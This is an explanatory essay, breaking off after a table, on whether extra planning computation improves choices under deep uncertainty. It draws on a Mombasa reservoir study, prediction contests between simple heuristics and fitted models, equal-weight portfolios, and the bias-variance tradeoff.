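# Whether more planning compute improves an agent's choices under deep uncertainty

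## What planning compute is and what deep uncertainty means

Planning compute is the computation an agent uses to compare possible actions before it takes one. The agent may be a person with a spreadsheet, a government department, a robot or a piece of software. A chess program uses planning compute to search positions before it moves. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, uses it to write tokens (words and pieces of words) before it gives its answer.

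Extra planning often helps. A chess program, for example, usually plays better when it has longer to search. The benefit is much less clear when an agent has little data, or when nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to the future it faces. More computation may then find a better action, change nothing, or lead the agent to an action that looks better in its own calculations but is actually worse.

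The Kenyan city of Mombasa, for example, expects its demand for water to double, and there is a proposal to dam the nearby Mwache river. Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, compared three designs: a small reservoir of 80 million cubic metres for $76.5 million, a large one of 120 million cubic metres for $99.2 million, and an expandable one that starts small and can later be raised to the larger size for another $49.6 million. The best choice depends on future rainfall. Climate models all project warming in the region, but some project more rain and others less. If the climate turns dry, the small dam that can't be expanded costs $77 million more than the best of the three designs, mostly because of water shortages. If it turns wet, the large dam costs $19 million more than the best.

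To choose among the designs, Fletcher and colleagues divided the possible futures into a grid of about 20,000 combinations of temperature, rainfall and construction stage for each of five twenty-year periods. They then calculated the cheapest action for each combination. More planning would mean using a finer grid, trying ten dam sizes instead of two, or running more than 100 weather simulations for each climate. These changes would take more computer time, but they wouldn't reveal whether rainfall over Mombasa will increase.

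### Certainty, risk and deep uncertainty

Under certainty, each action has one known result. An engineer who has surveyed a valley can calculate how much water a wall of a given height will hold back.

Under risk, an action has several possible results, and the agent has good grounds for assigning them probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases that belong to a group whose pattern of outcomes is known, either from calculation or from records. Calculation shows that a fair die lands on six one time in six. It can't give the chance that a particular building will burn down on a particular day, but an insurer with records of many buildings knows roughly how many burn in a year, which is enough to set a premium.

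Knight used "uncertainty" for cases that don't belong to any such group. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer calculates what he can and makes an estimate, but there are too few similar decisions to tabulate how often such estimates are wrong. Choosing the size of a reservoir is the same kind of decision. Knight thought the difference between risk and uncertainty was one of degree, since even factory extensions resemble one another to some extent.

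He also conceded that someone facing a single isolated case will act the same way whether or not the odds are measurable. A person who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, for example, has to bet as if the chances were even. But whether the odds are measurable matters a great deal for planning. A longer calculation about a fair die brings the planner closer to what will really happen over many throws, while a longer calculation about the urn brings the planner closer to what would happen if the fifty-fifty guess were right. If the urn in fact holds three red balls for every black one, an elaborate betting strategy built on even odds will still be wrong.

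Policy analysts later widened the idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the RAND research institute, defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's web page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the same three parts. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, also includes cases where people do not know which actions are available.

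The Mombasa reservoir qualifies on every count in the RAND definition:

- **Models.** The study used 21 runs of 15 climate models, which do not even agree on the direction of change in rainfall.
- **Probabilities.** Weighting each run by how well it matches past changes in the local climate gives a narrower range of futures than counting all the runs equally, and an analyst could defend either choice.
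- **Values.** The calculation charges $15 for every cubic metre of water that the city needs and does not get. Another analyst could argue for a different price.

Policy analysts have developed methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, and they use many of these to find actions that do tolerably well across a wide range of scenarios. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that the usual reliance on prediction can hinder good decisions.

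A lack of knowledge can easily be confused with a lack of computation. *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2017) discusses two examples from the statistician Leonard Savage, chess and planning a picnic. Chess has fixed and fully known rules, but it allows around 10^120 different sequences of moves, too many for any computer to work through. Planning a picnic involves no heavy calculation, but nobody can list in advance everything that might happen at one. The paper treats both as uncertainty because nobody can find the best option by calculation in either case. More planning compute would help a chess player by examining more sequences of moves, but it would not tell a picnic planner which possibilities they had failed to consider. The reservoir problem involves both difficulties, but mostly a lack of knowledge.

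### The parts of a planning agent

A planning agent has four parts, and extra computation can go wrong in a different way in each.

The *world model* represents what each action leads to. For Mombasa, it combines projections of temperature and rainfall, a model that calculates river flow from rainfall, and a model of how operators run the dam. The *objective* is the quantity the agent tries to maximize or minimize, here the total cost of construction, operation and water shortages. The *value estimate* is the agent's guess at how good a state or option is. The *search* compares actions using the other three.

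In the Mombasa study these parts meet in a standard formula, the Bellman equation:

V_t(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) ]

Here s is the current state (temperature, rainfall and what has been built so far) and a is an action, such as raising the dam. C is the cost in the current period. P is the probability, according to the world model, that the next state will be s′, and V_{t+1}(s′) is the value estimate for that state, meaning the cost still to come if the planner acts as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over all possible next states. The search tries each action and keeps the one with the lowest expected total cost. Since the value of each period depends on the value of the next one, the calculation starts with the last period, 2081–2100, and works backwards.

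Because the calculation starts from 2100, it ignores anything a dam does after that year, so enlarging one late in the century looks less worthwhile than it otherwise would. Most planners cannot start from the end. A chess program, for example, looks ahead a certain number of moves, called its search depth, and then estimates the value of the positions it has reached, perhaps based on the pieces each side has left.

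The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A planner multiplies an outcome k steps in the future by γ^k, so later outcomes count for less. These weights (1, γ, γ² and so on) add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps the planner takes into account. It is 10 steps with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99.

A discount rate of 3% a year, the rate in the main Mombasa scenario, corresponds to a γ of about 0.97 and an effective horizon of about 34 years. The dam should last 100 years, but a shortage in the hundredth year gets about 5% of the weight of the same shortage today. At 3%, Fletcher and colleagues' method selected the expandable dam in 90% of the simulated futures. When they repeated the analysis for the same dams without discounting, it selected the large dam in 80% of the futures, and the large dam performed best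 in 60%. Nassopoulos, Dumas and Hallegatte (2012), in *Adaptation to an uncertain climate change*, found a related effect for a reservoir in northern Greece. The choice of climate model made less difference at higher discount rates, because most of the change in climate comes late.

The effective horizon and the search depth are separate quantities. A planner's objective can include rewards over the next hundred steps while its search covers only the first five, so it has to estimate the value of the other ninety-five.

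### Data, flexibility and search

In the strict sense, planning compute is the computation an agent uses to search over a fixed model. People say that an agent "thought harder" or "did more analysis" when it does more of this search, but they also say so when it gathers more data or fits a more flexible model to the data it has.

The river-flow part of the Mombasa study shows the difference. Fletcher and colleagues had 14 years of monthly readings from the river basin's only usable flow gauge, which they used to tune a fairly simple model that averages soil properties over the whole catchment. *More data* would mean more gauges, or another twenty years of readings. *A more flexible model* could divide the catchment into thirty zones and estimate separate soil properties for each from the same 14 years of readings. *More search* would mean using the same river model to test more dam designs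 against more simulated weather.

Simulated weather is the most likely source of confusion because it looks like data. The study generated 10,000 artificial climate histories from each of its starting points. Generating more histories reduces the random error in the calculation, and quadrupling the number of independent histories halves the typical error in an average. But the average converges on the answer implied by the world model, including the effect of any mistake the climate models share. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because some of the climate models share whole components, while the statistical method treats the models as independent.

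The distinction between how flexible a model is and how much an agent searches affects how relevant different kinds of evidence are. Suppose a psychologist finds that a simple rule predicts house prices better than a statistical model with many variables. The finding concerns flexibility, because a flexible model can pick up accidental patterns in a small sample. It bears only indirectly on whether an agent should search less. An agent that searches over a badly fitted model relies on that model's errors, and the amount of search may affect how much those errors matter.

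The line is not always sharp in practice. An engineer who spends another month on the Mombasa calculation might notice that the river model leaves something out, or might think of repairing leaky pipes before building anything. Helgeson distinguishes structuring a decision, which includes working out the possible actions and the contingencies that matter, from making the choice that follows. The engineer would have spent part of the month on structuring. A language model that reasons at length may also do some structuring, such as recalling a relevant fact or dropping a bad assumption. So when longer reasoning improves an answer, the improvement may not have come from comparing more options.

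### What counts as a better choice

A choice is better if the action turns out better in the world, which the agent cannot observe when it chooses. Let Q(a) be the true value of action a, and Q̂(a) the agent's estimate of it. The agent picks the action with the highest Q̂. If it considers more actions and its existing estimates do not change, the highest Q̂ cannot fall, but the true value Q of the action it picks may. Judging planning by the agent's own estimates would therefore make more planning seem harmless even when it led to a worse action.

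Luck can make a bad decision look good. A city that builds the large dam for bad reasons will look wise after a dry century. A choice should therefore be judged by how well it does on average over the chance events that remain, given how the world really works. A researcher can run that test in a game, in a simulated environment or in a forecasting contest with thousands of cases, but not on the Mwache dam, which Mombasa can build only once. True outcomes are easiest to measure where uncertainty is least deep, which makes the whole subject awkward to study.

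Measuring outcomes also shows when a difference between two plans matters little. Nassopoulos and colleagues calculated the ideal size of their Greek reservoir under 19 climate models. Depending on the model and the discount rate, the ideal volume ranged from 34% below to 2% above the ideal for an unchanged climate, but building for the wrong climate cost only 0.3% to 2.8% of the project's net value. A planner could use a great deal of computation to get the volume exactly right and gain very little.

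There is a further question: better by whose objective? An agent usually works with a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people really want. The same Greek study shows how far apart the two can be. When its authors chose the reservoir that maximized benefits minus costs, less rain led to a *smaller* reservoir, because it was not worth paying to capture the little extra water available. Planners who instead set out to meet a fixed demand respond to less rain with a *larger* one. (The authors point out that their result depends on water keeping the same unit value as it becomes scarce.)

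Suppose a planning agent is choosing the size of a town's water system. It maximizes benefits minus costs, but the residents mainly want their taps to keep running. With little computation, the agent compares two standard sizes and picks the smaller. With more, it compares fifty sizes and finds an even smaller one with a higher net benefit. Its calculations are correct, but the residents have less water, so the extra planning has improved the choice by the agent's objective and made it worse by theirs.

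When people disagree about values, there may be no single objective to correct the proxy against. In Mombasa, a resident who values the water supply of the 2090s as much as today's has reason to prefer the large dam, while an official with other urgent uses for the money has reason to prefer the expandable one. A finer grid would give each of them a more exact answer, but it would not determine which discount rate the city should use.

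## Simple rules against fitted models in prediction contests

Since the 1970s, psychologists, marketing researchers and economists have run contests between fitted models and simple rules, checking predictions about schools, customers or share prices against what happened. A *fitted model* uses past data to estimate numbers, such as how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. A *simple rule*, which psychologists call a fast-and-frugal heuristic, ignores part of the available information by design. Simple rules have won some of these contests and tied others, often surprising the people who ran them, but fitted models have won several of the larger ones.

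### How the four rules work

*Take-the-best* answers questions with two options, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It relies on *cues*, facts that tend to go with the answer, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, a review of research on simple rules, break it into three steps:

1. Rank the cues by *validity*, the share of correct answers a cue gives among the pairs of cities it separates. If the city with the top-league team is the larger one in 90 out of 100 such pairs, the cue has a validity of 0.9.
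2. Go down the list until a cue separates the two cities.
3. Choose the city which that cue favours, and ignore all the remaining cues.

Suppose only the first of two cities has a top-league football team, while only the second has a university, a trade fair and an express rail station. If the football cue has the highest validity, take-the-best chooses the first city without using the other cues.

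*Equal weighting*, also known as tallying, counts every cue equally, so here it would choose the second city by three cues to one. It requires learning only which way each cue points. The usual alternative, linear regression, estimates a separate weight for each cue to best fit past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that cruder weights are often good enough. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* recounts that Dawes showed they can outperform clinical judgement and do surprisingly well against weights derived from data. When Dawes presented such results at conferences, distinguished audience members called them "impossible".

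A retailer can use the *hiatus rule* to judge which customers are still active. The retailer picks a cut-off, say nine months, and counts anyone who has bought something within that time as active and everyone else as inactive. Mail-order companies were already using a twelve-month version in the 1910s to decide whom to drop from their mailing lists.

An investor following the 1/N rule divides their money equally among the N available assets and trades at regular intervals to restore equal fractions. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, trace the idea to a fourth-century rabbi, who advised keeping a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

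### The contest on twenty datasets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best and equal weighting against regression on 20 datasets from biology, economics, sociology and other fields. The task was always to predict which of two objects scored higher on some measure, for example which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers split each dataset in half at random, trained every method on one half, and tested it on pairs from the other. They repeated this 1,000 times.

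The split matters because a method can match the cases it has already seen and still predict new ones badly. When the methods had seen all the answers in advance, regression scored 77% and take-the-best 75%, according to Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*, a review of the book that reported the contest. On new cases regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, list the scores on new cases for all the methods:

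| Method | Form of the cues | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | exact values | 76% |
| Regression | exact values | 76% |
| Naive Bayes (combines the validities of all cues) | high or low | 73% |
| Take-the-best | high or low | 71% |
| Equal weighting | high or low | 69% |
| Regression | high or low | 68% |
| Minimalist (tries cues in random order) | high or low | 65% |

The best-known version of the result, in which both simple rules beat regression, comes from the rows marked "high or low". For those rows, the researchers had split each numerical cue at its median, so that a school's average writing score became either high or low. Regression is built to use exact numbers, and when it had them it tied with take-the-best. The contest therefore shows that take-the-best can do as well as regression with much less information, not that a simple rule beats regression at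 its best. With high-or-low cues, take-the-best used 2.4 cues per question on average, while regression used all 7.7. Before seeing the results, experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

The datasets were also small. Collins notes that only two had more than 100 objects and many had between 10 and 30, which leaves 5 to 15 to learn from after the split. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran 19 of the datasets with only two to ten objects to learn from. Equal weighting was the most accurate method with two objects, and take-the-best with exact values was the most accurate with three to ten. With seven objects, take-the-best reached 74%, close to the 76% it achieved with half of each dataset. It rarely put the cues in the right order with so few objects, but it usually got each cue's direction right, which mattered more.

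More sophisticated models had mixed results against take-the-best. In a later chapter of the same book, Bayesian networks, which model how cues depend on one another, beat it by three percentage points. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested a neural network and other machine-learning methods on the German cities. Take-the-best did about as well as these methods when trained on up to 40% of the cities, but worse when trained on more. However, they had tested every method on all the cities, including the ones it was trained on, which rewards memorization. When Brighton repeated the test using only new cities, take-the-best was more accurate than the other methods at every sample size.

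### Larger contests and machine learning

Twenty small datasets, half of them from a single regression textbook, are a narrow basis for a general claim. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) collected 63 for *Learning From Small Samples*, each with 13 to 601 objects. The methods scored similarly when trained on half of each dataset: 74.7% for logistic regression, 74.6% for decision trees, 74.3% for take-the-best, 73.4% for a rule that uses only the best cue, and 72.5% for equal weighting.

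They also let the methods learn from one pair of objects at a time. Equal weighting, which came last with half the data, was generally the most accurate when there were very few pairs, partly because learning which way a cue points takes far fewer examples than learning good weights. If a cue gives the right answer 70% of the time, a learner has a 70% chance of getting its direction right after one informative example. The learner's expected accuracy on the next case is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is about 83% of the best the cue can do. Şimşek and Buckmann show that this proportion is never lower for any cue.

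*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) added stronger models, including random forests (large collections of decision trees) and support vector machines. Across 56 datasets, the simple rules were on average a few percentage points less accurate than the best algorithm, but in many datasets one of them was the most accurate for at least some sample sizes. A retailer might want the extra accuracy, or might prefer a rule that staff can apply in their heads.

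In the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, entrants forecast future values of time series. For a long time, simple statistical methods did about as well as complex ones. That changed with M4 in 2018, which used 100,000 series. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a standard method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. His forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than the organizers' benchmark, an average of three simple smoothing methods. All the entries that used machine learning alone did worse than that benchmark. In M5, in 2020, entrants forecast sales at Walmart stores, and machine learning methods took the top places. The winner beat the best standard benchmark by about 22%, but fewer than one team in ten beat that benchmark.

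The winners of M4 and M5 trained their models on many time series at once. A single product may have a short and erratic sales history, but a model can learn from thousands of similar products how weekends and holidays affect sales. A forecaster with little data about one case can therefore sometimes use data from other cases, provided they are similar.

### Which customers will come back

The best-known model tested against the hiatus rule is the Pareto/NBD model. It assumes that each customer buys at random at their own average rate and at some point leaves for good. The model estimates how these rates vary across customers, then uses the number and timing of each customer's purchases to calculate the probability that the customer is still active.

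Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) compared the hiatus rule with the fitted model on customers of a clothing retailer, an airline and a music seller. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and tested how well each method predicted which customers would buy again in the next 40 weeks. *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer 2015) reports that the rule was right for 83%, 77% and 77% of customers, respectively, and the model for 75%, 74% and 77%. The model was better at forecasting the total purchases of all customers.

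Experienced managers had recommended the rule's cut-offs and could draw on knowledge that was not in the 40 weeks of data. But the rule can do well without that knowledge. *Recency* (Artinger, Kozodi and colleagues, 2018) set the cut-off mechanically at half the length of the learning period and tested the rule on 60 datasets, 24 from retail and the rest from other subjects such as hospital admissions, droughts and sports championships. The rule had the highest average accuracy, ahead of random forests, logistic regression and Pareto/NBD. However, it was the best method in only 60% of the datasets, and the logistic regression lacked the usual protection against overfitting, the tendency to pick up accidental patterns.

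*A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts*, an independent study, reached the opposite conclusion for retail customers. It compared the model with simple rules on four tasks. The model was more accurate at predicting how often a customer would buy, which customers would remain active and who would be among the best customers. Forecasts of the date of the next purchase were too inaccurate to use. The hiatus rule had won or tied at predicting which customers would remain active in the 2008 comparison, but that success does not carry over to every set of customers.

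### Equal shares against optimized portfolios

Investment is closer to planning than pure prediction is, because the investor uses the fitted model to choose an action. In the standard theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor wants a high average return and a low variance. If μ is the list of expected returns above the safe interest rate, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances (how much each asset's return varies, and how far the returns move together), the ideal holdings are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. The investor has to estimate both μ and Σ from past returns. With 25 assets, that takes 350 estimates (25 averages and 325 variances and covariances), and with 50 assets it takes 1,325.

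DeMiguel and colleagues give an example of how much a small estimation error can distort a portfolio. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return as 9%, the formula sets the holdings in proportion to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100%, they come to 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second. An investor with $100 would have to sell $535 worth of borrowed shares in the second asset to buy $635 worth of the first. The optimization is correct for the estimated returns, but the one-point difference between them is an estimation error.

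Their study, published in 2009, compared 14 optimizing methods with 1/N on seven sets of monthly returns. They used three measures: the Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility), the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on any measure, even though several had been designed to cope with estimation error. Using US stock-market figures, they also calculated that the basic optimizing method would need about 3,000 months of data (250 years) for 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, before it could be expected to beat 1/N. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

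Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive nearly the same numbers from theory. When both the number of assets N and the number of months T are large, 1/N has the higher Sharpe ratio if

N/T > (1 − δ²) / (1 + δ²/S²)

where S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the truly ideal portfolio and δ is the fraction of it that 1/N achieves. With S at about 0.144, close to that of the S&P 500 share index, and δ at 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.0078. Optimization then needs about 3,200 months of data for 25 assets. The answer depends heavily on δ. If equal shares achieved only half the ideal Sharpe ratio, the formula would require about 430 months, or 36 years. The striking figure of 250 years therefore reflects how good 1/N already is in the stock market, as well as how hard returns are to estimate. Yuan and Zhou show that 1/N approaches the ideal as N grows if a single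 common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks average out.

Investors can beat 1/N, and several methods do so by estimating less or by trusting their estimates only in part:

- **Mixing.** *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof by Tu and Zhou (2011) that a mixture of 1/N and an optimized portfolio can outperform both. Yuan and Zhou find that such mixtures beat 1/N when there are few assets relative to the months of data, and fail when there are many.
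- **Estimating fewer things.** *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) describes two strategies by Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) that beat 1/N even after trading costs. They use only estimates of each asset's volatility or of its ratio of reward to risk.
- **Using other information.** For large numbers of assets, Yuan and Zhou improve on 1/N substantially by adding portfolios built from known pricing anomalies or from machine learning. They warn that nothing guarantees these will stay profitable.

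Equal weights nevertheless remain hard to beat. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 study and reached the conclusion in its title. The M6 competition of 2022–2023 asked entrants to invest in 100 shares and funds, and most teams did worse than the benchmark of equal holdings. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) finds that many real datasets come close to meeting a mathematical condition under which equal weights are exactly optimal, though its own method, which combines adaptive shrinkage with optimization, beats the benchmark models over one-month horizons.

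### When simple rules do well

Sample size matters most when a fitted model has many parameters to estimate. Equal weighting predicts better than fitted weights with a handful of examples and worse with dozens, while optimized portfolios need centuries of data. The usual explanation is that ignoring information adds some systematic error but makes a method less sensitive to chance variation in a small sample. Early research on equal weighting, which Gigerenzer and Brighton summarize, found that it does well when there are at most ten objects per cue, the cues overlap, and even the best weights explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome.

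But small samples can't be the whole explanation. In the 60 datasets of Artinger and colleagues, which contained 2,268 customers, cities or other cases on average, sample size did not predict where the hiatus rule would win. Its success depended on whether anything besides the time since the last event helped to predict the next one. For predicting the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest, the order in which the countries perform is much more informative than when a country last won, so more data wouldn't make the hiatus rule win there. More data also wouldn't help competing models much where the time since the last event already provides nearly all the useful information.

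Having more options favours 1/N, because each extra asset means more quantities to estimate and spreads the risk of an equal portfolio more widely. The contests on schools and cities did not test the effect of the number of options, because every question had two.

There is less evidence on changing environments. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that a rule that repeats the most recent figure for flu-related doctor visits forecast more accurately than Google Flu Trends, a complex system based on large amounts of data. A rule that relies on one recent number adapts quickly when conditions change. The 20-dataset contest, in which take-the-best did well, can't test this idea because its learning and test cases came from random halves of the same dataset, so conditions didn't change between them.

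### Fitting a model and searching for an action

Most of these contests vary how a method learns from data but hardly vary planning compute. Once a method has scored two schools, choosing the higher score takes no further search. The portfolio formula calculates the best holdings for the estimated returns in one step, so a faster computer would still produce 635% and −535%. Comparing the formula with 1/N shows the results of full optimization and of none, but not of anything in between. DeMiguel and colleagues did restrict some of their methods by banning negative holdings. One of these had the best Sharpe ratios of the 14 methods, but it was not statistically better than 1/N in any dataset.

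Take-the-best offers a closer comparison, because researchers can keep the form of the rule and vary how much computation they spend on ordering its cues. Ranking each cue by its own validity takes little computation. Greedy ordering takes more, because it recalculates the validities after choosing each cue, using only the pairs that the earlier cues have left undecided. Trying every possible order and direction takes the most, since there are 3,840 possible rules for five cues and about 3.7 billion for ten. On the German cities, the best possible order fitted 75.8% of the known answers, greedy ordering 75.6%, and ranking by validity 74.2%.

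The advantage disappeared on new cases. Şimşek and Buckmann found no difference between greedy ordering and the low-compute ranking in 22 of their 63 datasets. The low-compute ranking was better at some sample sizes and never worse in 35 datasets, and the reverse was true in four. In the other two, each method was better at some sample sizes. However, Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an artificial environment in which greedy ordering predicts better.

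This computation still goes into choosing a rule, before anyone uses the rule to choose an action. These contests also don't involve a sequence of actions, in which an error in predicting the first step carries over into the second.

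## Why ignoring information can reduce error

A burglar in Baltimore County, Maryland, committed 15 burglaries while living at a single address. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, compared two ways of guessing the address from a map of the crimes. The centroid method averages the crime locations. A more elaborate method assumes that burglars strike less often the further they are from home, gives every square on the map a probability of containing the home, and picks the most probable one. With all 15 crimes, the elaborate method found the home almost exactly, while the centroid was about 1.5 km out. When Brighton drew smaller random samples from the 15, the centroid was closer on average for samples of fewer than nine crimes.

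The centroid's error was much the same whichever crimes were in the sample, while the elaborate method's guesses varied widely from one small sample to the next. Statisticians call consistent error *bias* and variation between samples *variance*. The tradeoff between the two is the standard explanation for why take-the-best, equal weighting and 1/N can do well with little data.

### Bias, variance and noise

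Suppose the outcome in some case x is y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the true average outcome for such a case, and ε is chance variation with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². A forecaster draws a sample D of n past cases, fits a model to it, and predicts f̂_D(x). A different sample would have led to a different prediction. Let m(x) be the average prediction over all the samples of size n that the forecaster could have drawn. The error in a single prediction is then the sum of three gaps:

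y − f̂_D(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂_D(x)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the chance variation in a new case has nothing to do with the old sample, and because predictions fall above and below their own average in equal measure. What remains is

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + average over D of [f̂_D(x) − m(x)]²

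or noise plus bias squared plus variance. Noise is an average over the different outcomes that the same case could have. Variance is an average over the samples the forecaster could have drawn, all of the same size and from the same population. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction m(x). To score a method on a whole problem, a researcher also averages the three terms over all the cases x.

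A forecaster has only one sample and does not know f, so she cannot observe her own bias or variance. Brighton could calculate both for the burglar because the police had found the burglar's home. But the calculation understates the variance of estimates made from large samples, because a burglar who started again would choose different houses. Brighton drew every sample from the same 15 crimes, and any two samples of 14 are nearly identical, so the calculated variance had to be close to zero.

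### When a cue is worth estimating

In one example, an outcome y depends on a yes-or-no cue x, coded as +1 or −1. The cue's true weight is 0.2, so y = 0.2x + ε, where the noise ε has a variance of 1.

A forecaster who ignores the cue always predicts zero. She is off by 0.2 every time, which gives a squared bias of 0.04 and no variance. Another forecaster estimates the cue's weight by averaging x·y over n past cases. That estimate has no bias, but its variance is 1/n. Estimating is better only if 1/n is less than 0.04, which requires more than 25 cases. With ten cases, ignoring the cue gives an expected squared error of 0.04 and estimating its weight gives 0.10, on top of the noise that neither forecaster can avoid.

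Estimating a cue's weight, rather than ignoring the cue, reduces error on average only when there are more than σ²/w² cases, where w is the true weight. With σ = 1, the threshold is four cases for a weight of 0.5 and 100 for a weight of 0.1. In a model with many weak cues, each estimated weight adds its own error.

Overlap between cues raises the break-even point. When two cues usually agree, dropping one adds less error, because the weight on the other absorbs most of its effect. If their correlation is r, dropping one adds about w²(1 − r²) to the error instead of w². For a weight of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.0076, and the forecaster needs about 132 cases before the second cue is worth including. This helps explain why equal weighting does well when cues overlap.

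### Temperature curves and take-the-best

Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, show the same trade-off with London's daily temperatures in the year 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to the temperatures on 50 randomly chosen days, then used them to predict the temperatures on the other days. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each extra degree adds a parameter that lets the curve bend more. Each extra degree brought the curve closer to the 50 known days, but the error on the other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose, giving the classical U-shaped curve of prediction error against model complexity.

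Nobody knows the true curve behind London's weather, so the researchers invented a place whose temperature follows a polynomial of degree 3 exactly. They added measurement error with a variance of 4 and drew samples of 30 days. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they could not match the shape of the true curve. From degree 3 upwards, the bias was zero and the variance grew with each added degree. For curves fitted by least squares, the average variance on the sampled days is the number of parameters times the noise variance, divided by the number of days. That is 4 × 4/30, or about 0.53, for degree 3 and 11 × 4/30, or about 1.47, for degree 10. A polynomial of degree 10 can match the true curve exactly, but the forecaster has to estimate seven extra parameters whose true value is zero. Neither this simulation nor the London exercise tests what happens when conditions change,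 and the 20-dataset contest does not either.

Take-the-best has the same form and number of parameters as its greedy version. It reduces variance by ignoring dependencies between cues, so its estimates rest on more data. For example, ten cities make 45 pairs. If five of the cities have a top-league football team, that cue separates 25 pairs and leaves 20. Greedy ordering evaluates the next cue only on those 20, so it can use at most 12 pairs for that cue and at most six for the one after. Ordinary take-the-best uses all 25 pairs separated by any cue that splits the cities evenly.

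Brighton and Gigerenzer built two artificial environments to see when this matters. In the first, 33 objects are ordered by size, and each has all the cues of the one below it plus one more. Every cue that separates two objects therefore points to the right answer, and ordinary take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version. In the second, six cues work like the digits of a binary number, so each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. This structure suits a rule that stops at the first useful cue, and take-the-best makes no mistakes with enough data, but the greedy version was more accurate with less data. In both environments, differences in variance explained almost all of the gap. Ignoring dependencies can therefore raise or lower error depending on the environment, although it has improved predictions in many real datasets.

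### The "bias bias"

Brighton and Gigerenzer use the term *bias bias* for the habit of preferring models likely to have low bias while paying little attention to variance. Its symptoms include judging a model by how well it fits known data and assuming that more information and computation always make predictions more accurate.

In one contest, entrants had to predict who would buy an insurance policy. A later analysis found that differences between the entries came overwhelmingly from variance. The winner used naive Bayes, a method that ignores dependencies between cues. Many competitors had abandoned simple models for finely tuned ones before entering. Brighton gives another example from banking. Between 1988 and 2010, the Basel agreement on international bank regulation grew from 30 pages to 616. Haldane and Madouros tested models of bank failure on about 8,500 American banks, 442 of which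 had gone into receivership. When they fitted the models to small samples, a single measure of liquidity predicted failures better than a model with all five standard indicators.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a neglected kind of error, so the examples do not show how often simple models outperform complex ones. Averaging the predictions of many complex models also reduces variance, and it takes more computation than using a simple model.

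### Simple rules as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat ordinary regression but deny that ignoring information is the reason. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the weights before seeing any data, and updates it as data come in. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior. Parpart and colleagues argue that a forecaster who adds a suitable prior can use all the information without overreacting to it.

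*Ridge regression* is a common way to do this. It chooses the weights that minimize the squared error on past cases plus a penalty, θ times the sum of the squared weights. This is equivalent to using a prior centred on zero with variance σ²/θ. In the one-cue example, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary estimate by n/(n + θ). The best penalty there is θ = 25 for any sample size, which has the same effect as adding 25 past cases in which the cue made no difference.

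| Past cases | Error if the cue is ignored | Error of the ordinary estimate | Error of the ridge estimate (θ = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

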